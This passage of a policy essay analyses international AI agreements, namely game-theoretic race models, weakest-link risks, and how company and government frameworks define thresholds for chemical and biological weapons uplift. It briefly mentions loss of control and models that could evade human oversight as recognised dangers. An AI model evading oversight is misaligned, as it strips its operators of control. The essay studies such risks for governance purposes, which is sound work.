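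Disagreements over political content are harder to resolve than differences in vocabulary. In their Carnegie Endowment study, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that the main driver of China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, the United States warned against using the technology to censor or repress people. An American government could hardly accept a general duty to prevent "unsafe outputs" if Beijing could read it as covering criticism of the Communist Party.

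Negotiators could avoid this by omitting the general word and naming the weapons, as Amodei's proposal would. The official lists of risks only have to overlap, and the Chinese and American lists both include help with biological weapons. But the text would then leave out much of what each side calls safety.

Two governments may share a worry but rank it differently. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in May 2026 that Beijing cares more about falling further behind the United States than about non-state actors with dangerous models. The Institute for Peace and Diplomacy (2026) infers from this that the two sides "are not, in fact, negotiating about the same problem". McGuire's article recommends "maximum pressure" on China, so he is not a neutral judge of Chinese motives. But Sheehan and Singer lend his view some support, finding that China currently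 gives more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

The ranking looks similar in Washington. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI's growth, according to The Times of Israel. Delangue, whose company depends on open models, by contrast told the Council that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, Xinhua reported. Many governments without a frontier developer may worry more about this asymmetry than about bioterrorism.

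A low ranking matters less when a measure requires little sacrifice. A government can agree to check DNA orders without putting bioterrorism at the top of its list, because the checks take little effort. Forgoing the release of a valuable model is a larger sacrifice. Rankings can also change as governments come to see themselves as vulnerable. Edelman reports in Brookings' *From Geneva* that Chinese participants are among those who have raised bioterrorism by non-state actors as a real concern, and his colleague Ryan Hass expects progress where both sides recognise a mutual vulnerability. The objection therefore limits the argument but does not defeat it, because the shared interest is real, even if it may only be strong enough to support measures that require little sacrifice.

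A country with the best models may also conclude that it can protect itself by deciding who gets access to them. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's latest systems, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If only American models can provide dangerous help, and American companies know who their customers are, the US government may see little reason to negotiate with other countries.

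This reasoning holds only while the lead lasts. The best open-weight models are only months behind, and theft of a leading model could shorten the gap. Controls on foreign customers also don't stop an aggrieved citizen with an account. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further, arguing that export controls have failed to restrict the spread of AI effectively and may weaken the countries that impose them. That conclusion suits most of their contributors, and it overlooks the value of delay. A government can use a few months to prepare vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders. But the leading state still needs other countries to prevent the release of a contagious pathogen, and that need grows as their models improve.

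### What governments have put in writing

Official documents can show whether governments recognise the common danger. China's most detailed public text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator published in September 2025. As Sheehan and Singer quote it, the framework includes the risk that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework proposes that developers leave sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

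The framework addresses loss of control by requiring that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" and suggesting emergency devices such as circuit breakers. In a commentary reported by the state newspaper China Daily, the Beijing law professor Hong Yanqing connected this principle with runaway risks that could threaten human survival. The framework is not binding, and the weapons risks are only some of the nearly thirty it lists. Sheehan and Singer judge that its main audience is Chinese regulators and companies, which makes it a more credible statement of officials' worries than a speech to foreigners would be.

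The European Union's AI Act addresses both dangers. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Examples in its preamble include lower barriers to developing CBRN weapons and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The United States government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that the most powerful models may pose "novel national security risks", including in the development of CBRN weapons, and that malicious actors could use AI to make harmful pathogens. It says less about loss of control, which it treats largely as a matter of making AI predictable enough for defence and other critical uses. According to The Indian Express, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that such bodies should share practices that build "domestic capacity"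 rather than set up global regulation. His opposition to global regulation is compatible with the Action Plan's account of the danger.

India emphasises access. The declaration of the AI summit it hosted in February 2026 opens with "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It states that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, and it puts human capital and wider access first among its themes. As a summit text, it also reflects other participants' views. India's own AI governance guidelines, from November 2025, do list loss of control among the risks, alongside more familiar problems such as deepfakes and discrimination.

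The Chinese, European and American texts agree fairly closely about weapons. They differ more about loss of control, which is surprising because no government has a reason to want a model that ignores its operators. Political systems do not explain this difference well, since the Chinese and European descriptions are closer to each other than either is to the American one. States split similarly in a February 2026 vote on the UN's scientific panel. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted to appoint its members, while the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

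### The smallpox precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox despite their Cold War rivalry, and kept up the work through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the goal to the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency. The assembly adopted it in 1959, and WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967 under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States contributed money and many of the specialists who traced outbreaks. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

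The cooperation against smallpox strongly supports step 4. Two states with opposed political systems recognised a common biological danger and acted on it through a UN agency, although they trusted each other on little else. Smallpox also satisfied the first and third premises, because travellers carried the virus across borders and no country could safely stop vaccinating while it circulated elsewhere.

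Smallpox eradication is an imperfect parallel to AI because it required each side to give up less. Vaccinating a village helped everyone, whether or not the other superpower kept its promises, and neither country had an industry that depended on smallpox. A limit on frontier models would restrict one of the most valuable industries in both the United States and China, and a country that observed it alone might fall behind the other. Success against smallpox was also easier to confirm, since the disease left visible marks on its victims and health workers could search for cases.

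The two governments cooperated against smallpox, but the Soviet Union also secretly developed it as a weapon, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Part of that work took place while it was donating vaccine. The Soviet government presumably did want to protect its population from the natural disease, but it also wanted the virus as a weapon.

Screening DNA orders is the measure now under discussion that most resembles the smallpox campaign. Each country that adopts it makes the others somewhat safer, and none has to give up a leading position in AI. An agreement to withhold a model's weights is more like arms control, because each side would have to give up something useful and would want to know that the other had done the same.

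## Why a common danger need not lead to agreement

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call international cooperation "the most rational choice". It may well be the best choice for all countries collectively, but each government decides for itself, and one that holds back a valuable model has to consider what happens if its rival deploys one. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when a shared interest is enough to produce restraint.

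### A two-state example

Suppose two rival states each choose between holding back powerful models until they have adequate safeguards (restraint) and developing and releasing them as fast as possible (racing). The table gives invented numbers for how good each outcome is for each state, counting wealth, security and influence together.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
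| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. A promise to restrain does not solve the problem, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

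The table leaves out the common danger. Let L be the loss each state expects if either races, for instance from an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. An expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 20 makes L equal to 2. Both states subtract L from their payoffs in every case except mutual restraint.

Now let q be the chance, as A sees it, that B will restrain.

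- If A restrains, it gets 3 with chance q and −L otherwise, which averages 3q − L + qL.
- If A races, it gets 4 − L with chance q and 1 − L otherwise, which averages 3q + 1 − L.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when qL ≥ 1, so q must be at least 1/L. If L is below 1, that threshold is above 100%, and A should race even if it trusts B completely. The threshold is 50% when L = 2 and 10% when L = 10.

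At L = 2, racing alone now brings a state 2 and mutual restraint still brings 3, so neither state wants to be the first to break a working agreement. But if A expects B to race, A does better by racing too, because it then loses 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

Agreement therefore depends on how large leaders think the loss is and how far they trust each other. Leaders on both sides have to be worried. If A estimates the loss, L, at 4 and B estimates it at 0.8, B will race, and so will A if it knows B's estimate. Shared evidence could bring the two estimates closer.

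### How large the danger has to be

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon analyse a similar choice for two countries racing towards AI that could replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. If either country speeds up at the expense of safety, both suffer a shared harm, c, which can include the misuse of a model to create new weapons of mass destruction.

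In their model, the temptation to race equals the increase in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much more it values coming first than coming second. If being the only country to race would raise that chance from 50% to 80%, the temptation is 30% of the difference in value. When c is smaller than the temptation, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual racing is stable too. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

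Even a fairly small chance of disaster may be enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the others do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a 10% chance of losing control of AI is enough if that would be nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that a leader might value winning far more than this, for example if he hoped that the technology would save him from ageing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who wants to race because the first superintelligent AI would overpower every army should also fear that rivals might go to war to stop it, and that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it.

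Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger danger need not bring restraint. Once a race is under way, each side assumes that the other will continue. Since a catastrophe would hit both sides, each expects to face the same harm whether it waits or deploys, so that harm does not affect its choice. Likewise, in the two-state example, if A is sure that B will race, racing beats restraint by exactly 1, however large L is. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the prize for coming first would remain.

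This conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is Tan's assumption that the country in second place gets almost nothing, which is hard to believe of a race to release models that other companies match within months. The other is that a country that holds back does nothing to reduce the danger. This is also true in the two-state example, where the first state to race causes the whole loss. If instead each state that races adds a separate loss M to both, racing adds M to a state's own losses whatever its rival does. Restraint is then always better when M is above 1, and trust hardly matters.

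Models that can help with a pathogen probably fall somewhere between these cases. A second open-weight model with the same abilities adds little danger because attackers already have the first, but another poorly guarded laboratory creates a new chance of theft.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let each country's caution count in this way. They ask when a state would gain from pausing work on superintelligence, and they assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything and little doubt about the technology, their formulas give these results:

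| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe victory is | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if they trust each other, and race if they do not |
| More than about 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three zones in a model of two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Low risk leads only to racing, medium risk can lead to racing or restraint, and high risk rules out a permanent race. They also find that faster progress in safety favours restraint.

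These models cannot show which zone the world is in, because nobody has measured the loss. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues' paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence for now. Most of this literature is about loss of control. The expected loss from CBRN misuse alone may be smaller, and the trials so far leave it very uncertain. A government could therefore read the same evidence as its rival and honestly estimate that L is below 1.

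A state could still accept restraint if it gives up little by doing so. If racing in the example always gained it 0.1 instead of 1, and L stayed at 2, the threshold would fall from 50% to 5%. Screening DNA orders is closer to this case than withholding models is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, similarly treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

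### What two states leave out

A real agreement would need more than two participants, and confidence that all of them will keep it falls quickly as the number grows. A state that is 90% sure of each of four rivals, judged independently, is only 66% sure that all four will comply. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to leave less room for a stable pause.

Companies, not governments, develop most frontier models. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide the choice, but a government that wants restraint may fail to impose it on an industry that has money and voters' support. It may also hesitate to bind its own companies while foreign competitors remain unrestricted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists this competitive pressure among the reasons researchers want international agreements as well as national rules. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians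 have incentives of their own, and an American president who faces an election within four years may not choose what is best for the country over twenty years.

Repeated dealings make cooperation easier. When two states expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, each can punish a breach by racing afterwards, and the fear of losing future benefits can deter both from cheating. If they know which round will be the last, the threat fails in that round and then, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one. Abraham and colleagues think that AI resembles a repeated game with an unknown end, because one decisive advance could end it at any time. In their model, cooperation is easier to sustain if that advance seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each state must also be able to detect the other's cheating in order to punish it.

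A gap in power between states can make agreement easier or harder. Roussel and colleagues find the pressure to race strongest when two states are almost level. With a larger gap, the leader may feel safe enough to pause, but the state behind may see the pause as its only chance to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to take more risks in a game where they chose between safe and unsafe development. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each, reduced by the accumulated risk of losing it, so they did worse than the safe pair only if that risk exceeded about 13%. The stakes in such a game are tiny compared with those a government faces, but the effect of falling behind suggests that the country in second place may be harder to persuade.

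### The weakest link

In the two-state example, the states threaten each other by racing. Terrorists and criminals need only one dangerous model without safeguards, from any country. Economists call protection against them a weakest-link good because the least careful provider determines how safe everyone is, just as a sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers are able to release a dangerous model and that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so without safeguards. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 40%, even though each developer is fairly careful.

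An agreement might cut each member's chance of failure from 5% to 1%. If five of the ten developers joined, the chance of at least one failure would fall to about 26%. If nine joined, it would fall to about 13%, and the one developer outside would account for more than a third of the remaining risk. This is the argument for wide membership. Real developers' failures are not independent, however. Several developers might rely on the same faulty safeguard and fail together, which would make the chance of at least one failure without an agreement lower than 40% but make several failures at once more likely.

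Good intentions do not remove the problem. If ten developers honestly judge whether a model is safe to publish, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies to AI companies the idea that the more well-meaning actors decide separately on imperfect knowledge, the more likely one of them is to do harm by mistake.

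However, only a few developers matter at any one time. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie AI applications used by billions of people. If only two companies could build a model with a certain dangerous ability, the same 5% each would give a total of about 10%. The number of such companies rises as costs fall and methods spread. An agreement could therefore begin with the governments that host the first ones, but other countries would need to join before their own developers caught up. Joining early would require little of these countries at first, but they might still refuse to give up an industry they hope to have later.

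### Relative gains, free-riding, secrecy and speed

Each state in the example cares only about its own result. Realists, a school of thought in international relations, argue that rivals also compare results, because the other side can turn its gains into military power. This concern with relative gains can destroy an agreement that would benefit both. If each state subtracted half of its rival's result from its own, the level of trust needed for restraint would rise from 1/L to 5/L. At L = 2, no amount of trust would be enough, and L would have to reach 10 before the required level fell back to 50%. A state that cared only about the gap between the two results would ignore the common loss, since it hurts both equally.

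Rivals can more easily share work that hardly affects the gap between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the product of a meeting of scientists from several regions, compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. It suggests that AI developers could likewise cooperate on risk evaluations and risk-management standards. The comparison is weaker for biological weapons, because a detailed test of a model's abilities may itself contain dangerous information.

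Free-riding has a different motive from racing. A free-rider wants others to pay for its safety, and may have no hope of leading in AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and proposes a joint international research project to which members would contribute. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. A country could also free-ride by using lax rules to attract developers of dangerous models. It would keep the jobs and taxes but bear only part of the harm.

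Military secrecy makes trust harder to build. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a delay between when a company develops a capability and when its rival can see it. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, companies continue to show restraint only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China, whose armed forces have more reason than a company to hide what they can do.

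Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verifying that states are holding back, because they think a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That may be true of superintelligence, but a model that can help someone develop a pathogen may be the same one that a hospital uses for vaccine research. A state could not show that it had no such model without giving up the vaccine research too, so it would instead have to offer evidence of how the model is safeguarded and who uses it.

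AI also advances faster than diplomacy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that one company completed a frontier data centre in about four months. Both periods are shorter than the gap between the Global Dialogue's first two sessions. Finke recommends letting parties leave an agreement at four months' notice, so that they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites require longer notice. A short notice period makes it safer to join, but it also makes the other members' promises less valuable, since any of them could leave before the next meeting.

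### The case against early global rules

Some critics take the danger seriously but still think global rules would come too soon, partly because governments would lock in their mistakes. Negotiators who relied on the 2025 laboratory trial might set limits too loose for later models, while others who relied on a frightening test score might forbid useful research. Either group would find its treaty hard to change. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties to a treaty without an exit clause generally need everyone's consent to end it. Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse.

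Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. A large company can spread the cost of tests, lawyers and secure buildings over many customers, while a new competitor may not be able to afford them. A limit on new models could similarly preserve the leading country's advantage. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. They also report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow frontier development. All four run companies that such rules might protect. But their support is weak evidence about their motives, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that care only about profit also want to slow down when a disaster would end those profits.

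Companies and governments that benefit from an agreement have a reason to keep it. Finke warns that they might spend money to prolong the limits even after safe development has become possible. Developers who want the limits lifted might work to satisfy the letter of the conditions.

Another objection concerns restraint by one country alone. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, as warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A mutual agreement answers this objection only to the extent that China keeps it, so the dispute is again about trust. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and ethics, finds the same dispute among scholars. Papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and differ mainly over whether cooperation can be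 credible and enforceable.

Early rules may be wrong, as critics say, but governments can amend a bad treaty, even if slowly, while they cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. As a compromise, Finke proposes a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This would reduce the harm from an early mistake, but a state that expected the limit to expire could use the time to prepare for a faster race afterwards.

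The objections apply most to detailed technical limits, which go out of date quickly. They apply much less to a ban on a particular use, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments that agreed on such a ban would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to release.

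## What a threshold for dangerous capability would have to say

An agreement to hold back dangerous models must specify how to tell which models are dangerous, and general words do not do this. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Rwanda, endorsed AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". They could agree easily because each government remained free to decide what those words required. "Safe and secure deployment" is just as easy to endorse, but until somebody has settled how much control is adequate for which model, a company cannot comply with it and a foreign government cannot complain of a breach.

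A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which agreed safeguards become necessary. Anthropic describes its own thresholds as "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds certain abilities, the company introduces stricter safeguards. This form suits diplomacy because governments that disagree about how soon models will help terrorists can still agree on what should happen when one does.

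### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold might read like this invented example: if a national AI safety institute finds that biology students are at least twice as likely to finish a set laboratory task with a model as with the internet alone, the developer may offer the model only with monitoring and customer checks. It specifies the task, the people using the model, the baseline, the test, the cutoff, who judges the result and the safeguards that follow. Changing any of these can reverse the result for the same model.

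Because the real task is illegal, the test must use a substitute, and negotiators must choose how much of the real task it covers. A model might help someone grow a virus but not help them spread it. The choice of who takes the test matters as much, since a specialist can use advice that a beginner can't.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures uplift against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. If ten models appear in succession, each only slightly more helpful than the one before, the tenth may still give a great deal of uplift compared with 2021. A moving baseline measures how much danger a particular release adds, which seems fairer to a company whose competitor has already published the same ability. But one reckless open-weight release would then make every later model look harmless. The fixed baseline is hard to test against because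 researchers can't easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

Test results depend on how hard the evaluators try. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public history of its safety policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic 2026). According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for European and Californian regulators, a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of a model. A threshold should therefore specify whether evaluators test the model without its safeguards, which tools they use and how much time they have.

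The threshold should also specify when testing takes place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before employees start using a research model and before customers get access. A test required only before public release would again leave out internal use.

There are at least two ways to measure how much a model helps with a task. Suppose a model raises the success rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 0.4% and on an easier one from 6% to 9%. The relative gain is larger on the hard task, where success quadruples rather than rising by half, but the absolute gain is larger on the easier task, with thirty more successes per thousand attempts rather than three. A threshold defined as "meaningful" help doesn't specify which gain counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's wording could refer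 to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

A treaty would have to set the burden of proof as well as the number, or two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same trial. The 2025 laboratory trial neither showed that models double novices' success on a typical task nor ruled it out. If the threshold were a doubling, a regulator who required proof of danger would clear those models, while one who required proof of safety would restrict them. OpenAI took the second approach to cyberattacks in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its model Astra.

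At present, developers usually judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approves the choice of reviewers. These arrangements may work well inside a company, but a rival government has little reason to accept the conclusions reached under them.

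A threshold would have to specify the safeguards in as much detail as the danger. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity and would have stronger safeguards for its release. Those safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI had defined the danger, measured it and chosen the safeguards itself. Safeguards are also expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A government whose companies bore such a cost would want to know that foreign competitors did too.

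### How the existing wordings compare

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower level for existing weapons and a higher one mainly for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, gives the wording of CB-1. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, quotes the current wording of CB-2 in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

Governments have been less exact. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. It requires those with the most capable models to assess CBRN risks, but has them set their own risk tiers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 addresses these risks by having developers leave sensitive material out of training data, which does not require them to measure what the finished model can do.

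| Wording | Whom the model helps | To do what | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Design and use a new chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential | The same team with a world-leading specialist |
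| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological one automatically | None given |
| Google DeepMind, critical CBRN level (2025) | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | Expected harm without the model |
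| EU code of practice | Malicious actors | Develop, acquire or use CBRN weapons more easily, or to greater effect | Left to the developer |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Extremist groups and terrorists | Acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | None given |
| Seoul statement | Non-state actors | Develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons | None given |

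All of these cover chemical and biological weapons, and most have terrorists or people without advanced training in mind, which gives negotiators a fair amount of common ground to start from. Radiological weapons are less firmly covered. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological help only as a subject for further research. Even its chemical rating is partly an inference, because the company prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators of both chemical and biological risk.

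These similarities can be misleading. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical training, while most participants in the laboratory trial had hardly any experience, so their failures do not prove that a model is below OpenAI's High level. High requires only that people can create a weapon, but CB-1 requires that they can also use it. A model that could run a laboratory on its own and make a known pathogen would reach OpenAI's Critical level, but it would stay below CB-2 if it could not replace a world-leading specialist.

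"Critical" is the word most likely to cause trouble in a treaty, because companies define it differently. OpenAI uses it for the upper of its two levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats CBRN help as a kind of misuse, and its critical level for such help concerns attackers without great resources, which makes it closer to OpenAI's lower level, High. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the company has added a "tracked" level below critical, which prompts an earlier assessment. If a treaty imposed safeguards on "critical" models but let each company keep its own definition, it would probably restrict Google's models well before OpenAI's.

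OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's framework for regulators also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which matches Californian law. Yet both documents define the CBRN tiers by the same abilities, in almost the same words. OpenAI wrote the regulatory framework partly to satisfy the EU code, so in practice it has used thresholds it had already chosen to address the code's general duty.

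Companies can also rewrite their thresholds quickly. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Its earlier CB-2 threshold referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since 26 May, the threshold has required that a model be able to replace scarce human experts, so that a well-resourced team could do without "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its earlier conclusions would not change, but ConductAtlas notes that the company made that judgement alone. About two weeks after the revision, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 its uncertain rating below CB-2. There is no evidence that the new wording changed the result, but a government that had relied on the old wording would still want a say in any revision, and perhaps a retest under both versions.

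### Thresholds and red lines

A threshold attaches conditions to a model, whereas a red line forbids a use or behaviour outright. "Nobody may use AI to develop a biological weapon" is a red line, and a court could apply it by looking at what a person did, without any score or baseline. "Nobody may release a model that substantially helps with biological weapons" works as a threshold, because someone has to measure the help and decide what is substantial. The red line that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024 has the same difficulty, because it depends on the words "substantially increase".

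The terms "red line" and "threshold" are not used consistently. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It has yellow lines for early warning, and its red lines are thresholds beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment.

In September 2025 campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. It listed dangers, including engineered pandemics, but did not specify any red lines. Some critics who favoured regulation objected that this reduced the call to a request for good rules. Supporters might agree on the phrase and later discover that they wanted different prohibitions. The campaign separately gave the example of a ban on deploying systems that facilitate the development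 of weapons of mass destruction. Critics replied that existing models arguably do so already, if any help counts.

The organisers answered that the exact wording has to be negotiated, and that including specific lines in the text could have ended the initiative. A technical body could later turn the agreed lines into tests and keep them up to date. They also pointed to industries such as aviation, where regulators set a numerical limit on the chance of disaster. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, but engineers can design to it. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it leaves the hard part, agreeing on the wording, still to be done. Governments had about fifteen months to do it under the call.

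### The Seoul promise

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from the 27 countries and the EU planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

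The publicity claimed more than the text did. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that they would "set red lines", although the article added that the statement lacked specificity. MLex (2024) reported that China took part in the discussions in person but did not join the agreement. Even a fully successful agreement would therefore have left out the country whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

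The Paris summit in February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no such thresholds, and the governments do not appear to have published a joint proposal since. The Seoul text named no body to draft the thresholds and set no penalty for delay, so nobody in particular was responsible when the date passed. Companies at the Seoul summit had also promised to publish safety frameworks, and several did, so the thresholds that exist are mostly the companies' own.

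Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and chairs the G20 in 2027. In late 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would rest on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers and keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". These are still principles, but the AI Security Institute is to publish details of international standards for discussion, which may come closer to a threshold. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

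On the day Burnham spoke, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before their models pass successive levels of ability. These levels would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A single number for every model is attractive to negotiators, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the company's figures.

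Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of weapons capability, because a developer could remove virology from a model's training data and hardly change how well the model predicts ordinary text. Governments might therefore use perplexity to choose which models to examine, but they would still need a biological test to find out what those models can do.

### One model, three kinds of release

Suppose a model crosses the hypothetical threshold above, meaning that biology students are more than twice as likely to finish the laboratory task with its help. The developer could offer it to the public through its own servers, offer it only to laboratories it has vetted, or publish the weights.

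| Safeguard | Public access through a provider | Vetted laboratories only | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works for most users | Relaxed for approved work | Users can remove it |
| Filters on questions and answers | Yes | Yes, adjusted to the work | Only if the user runs them |
| Monitoring | Yes, over very many users | Yes, over few | No |
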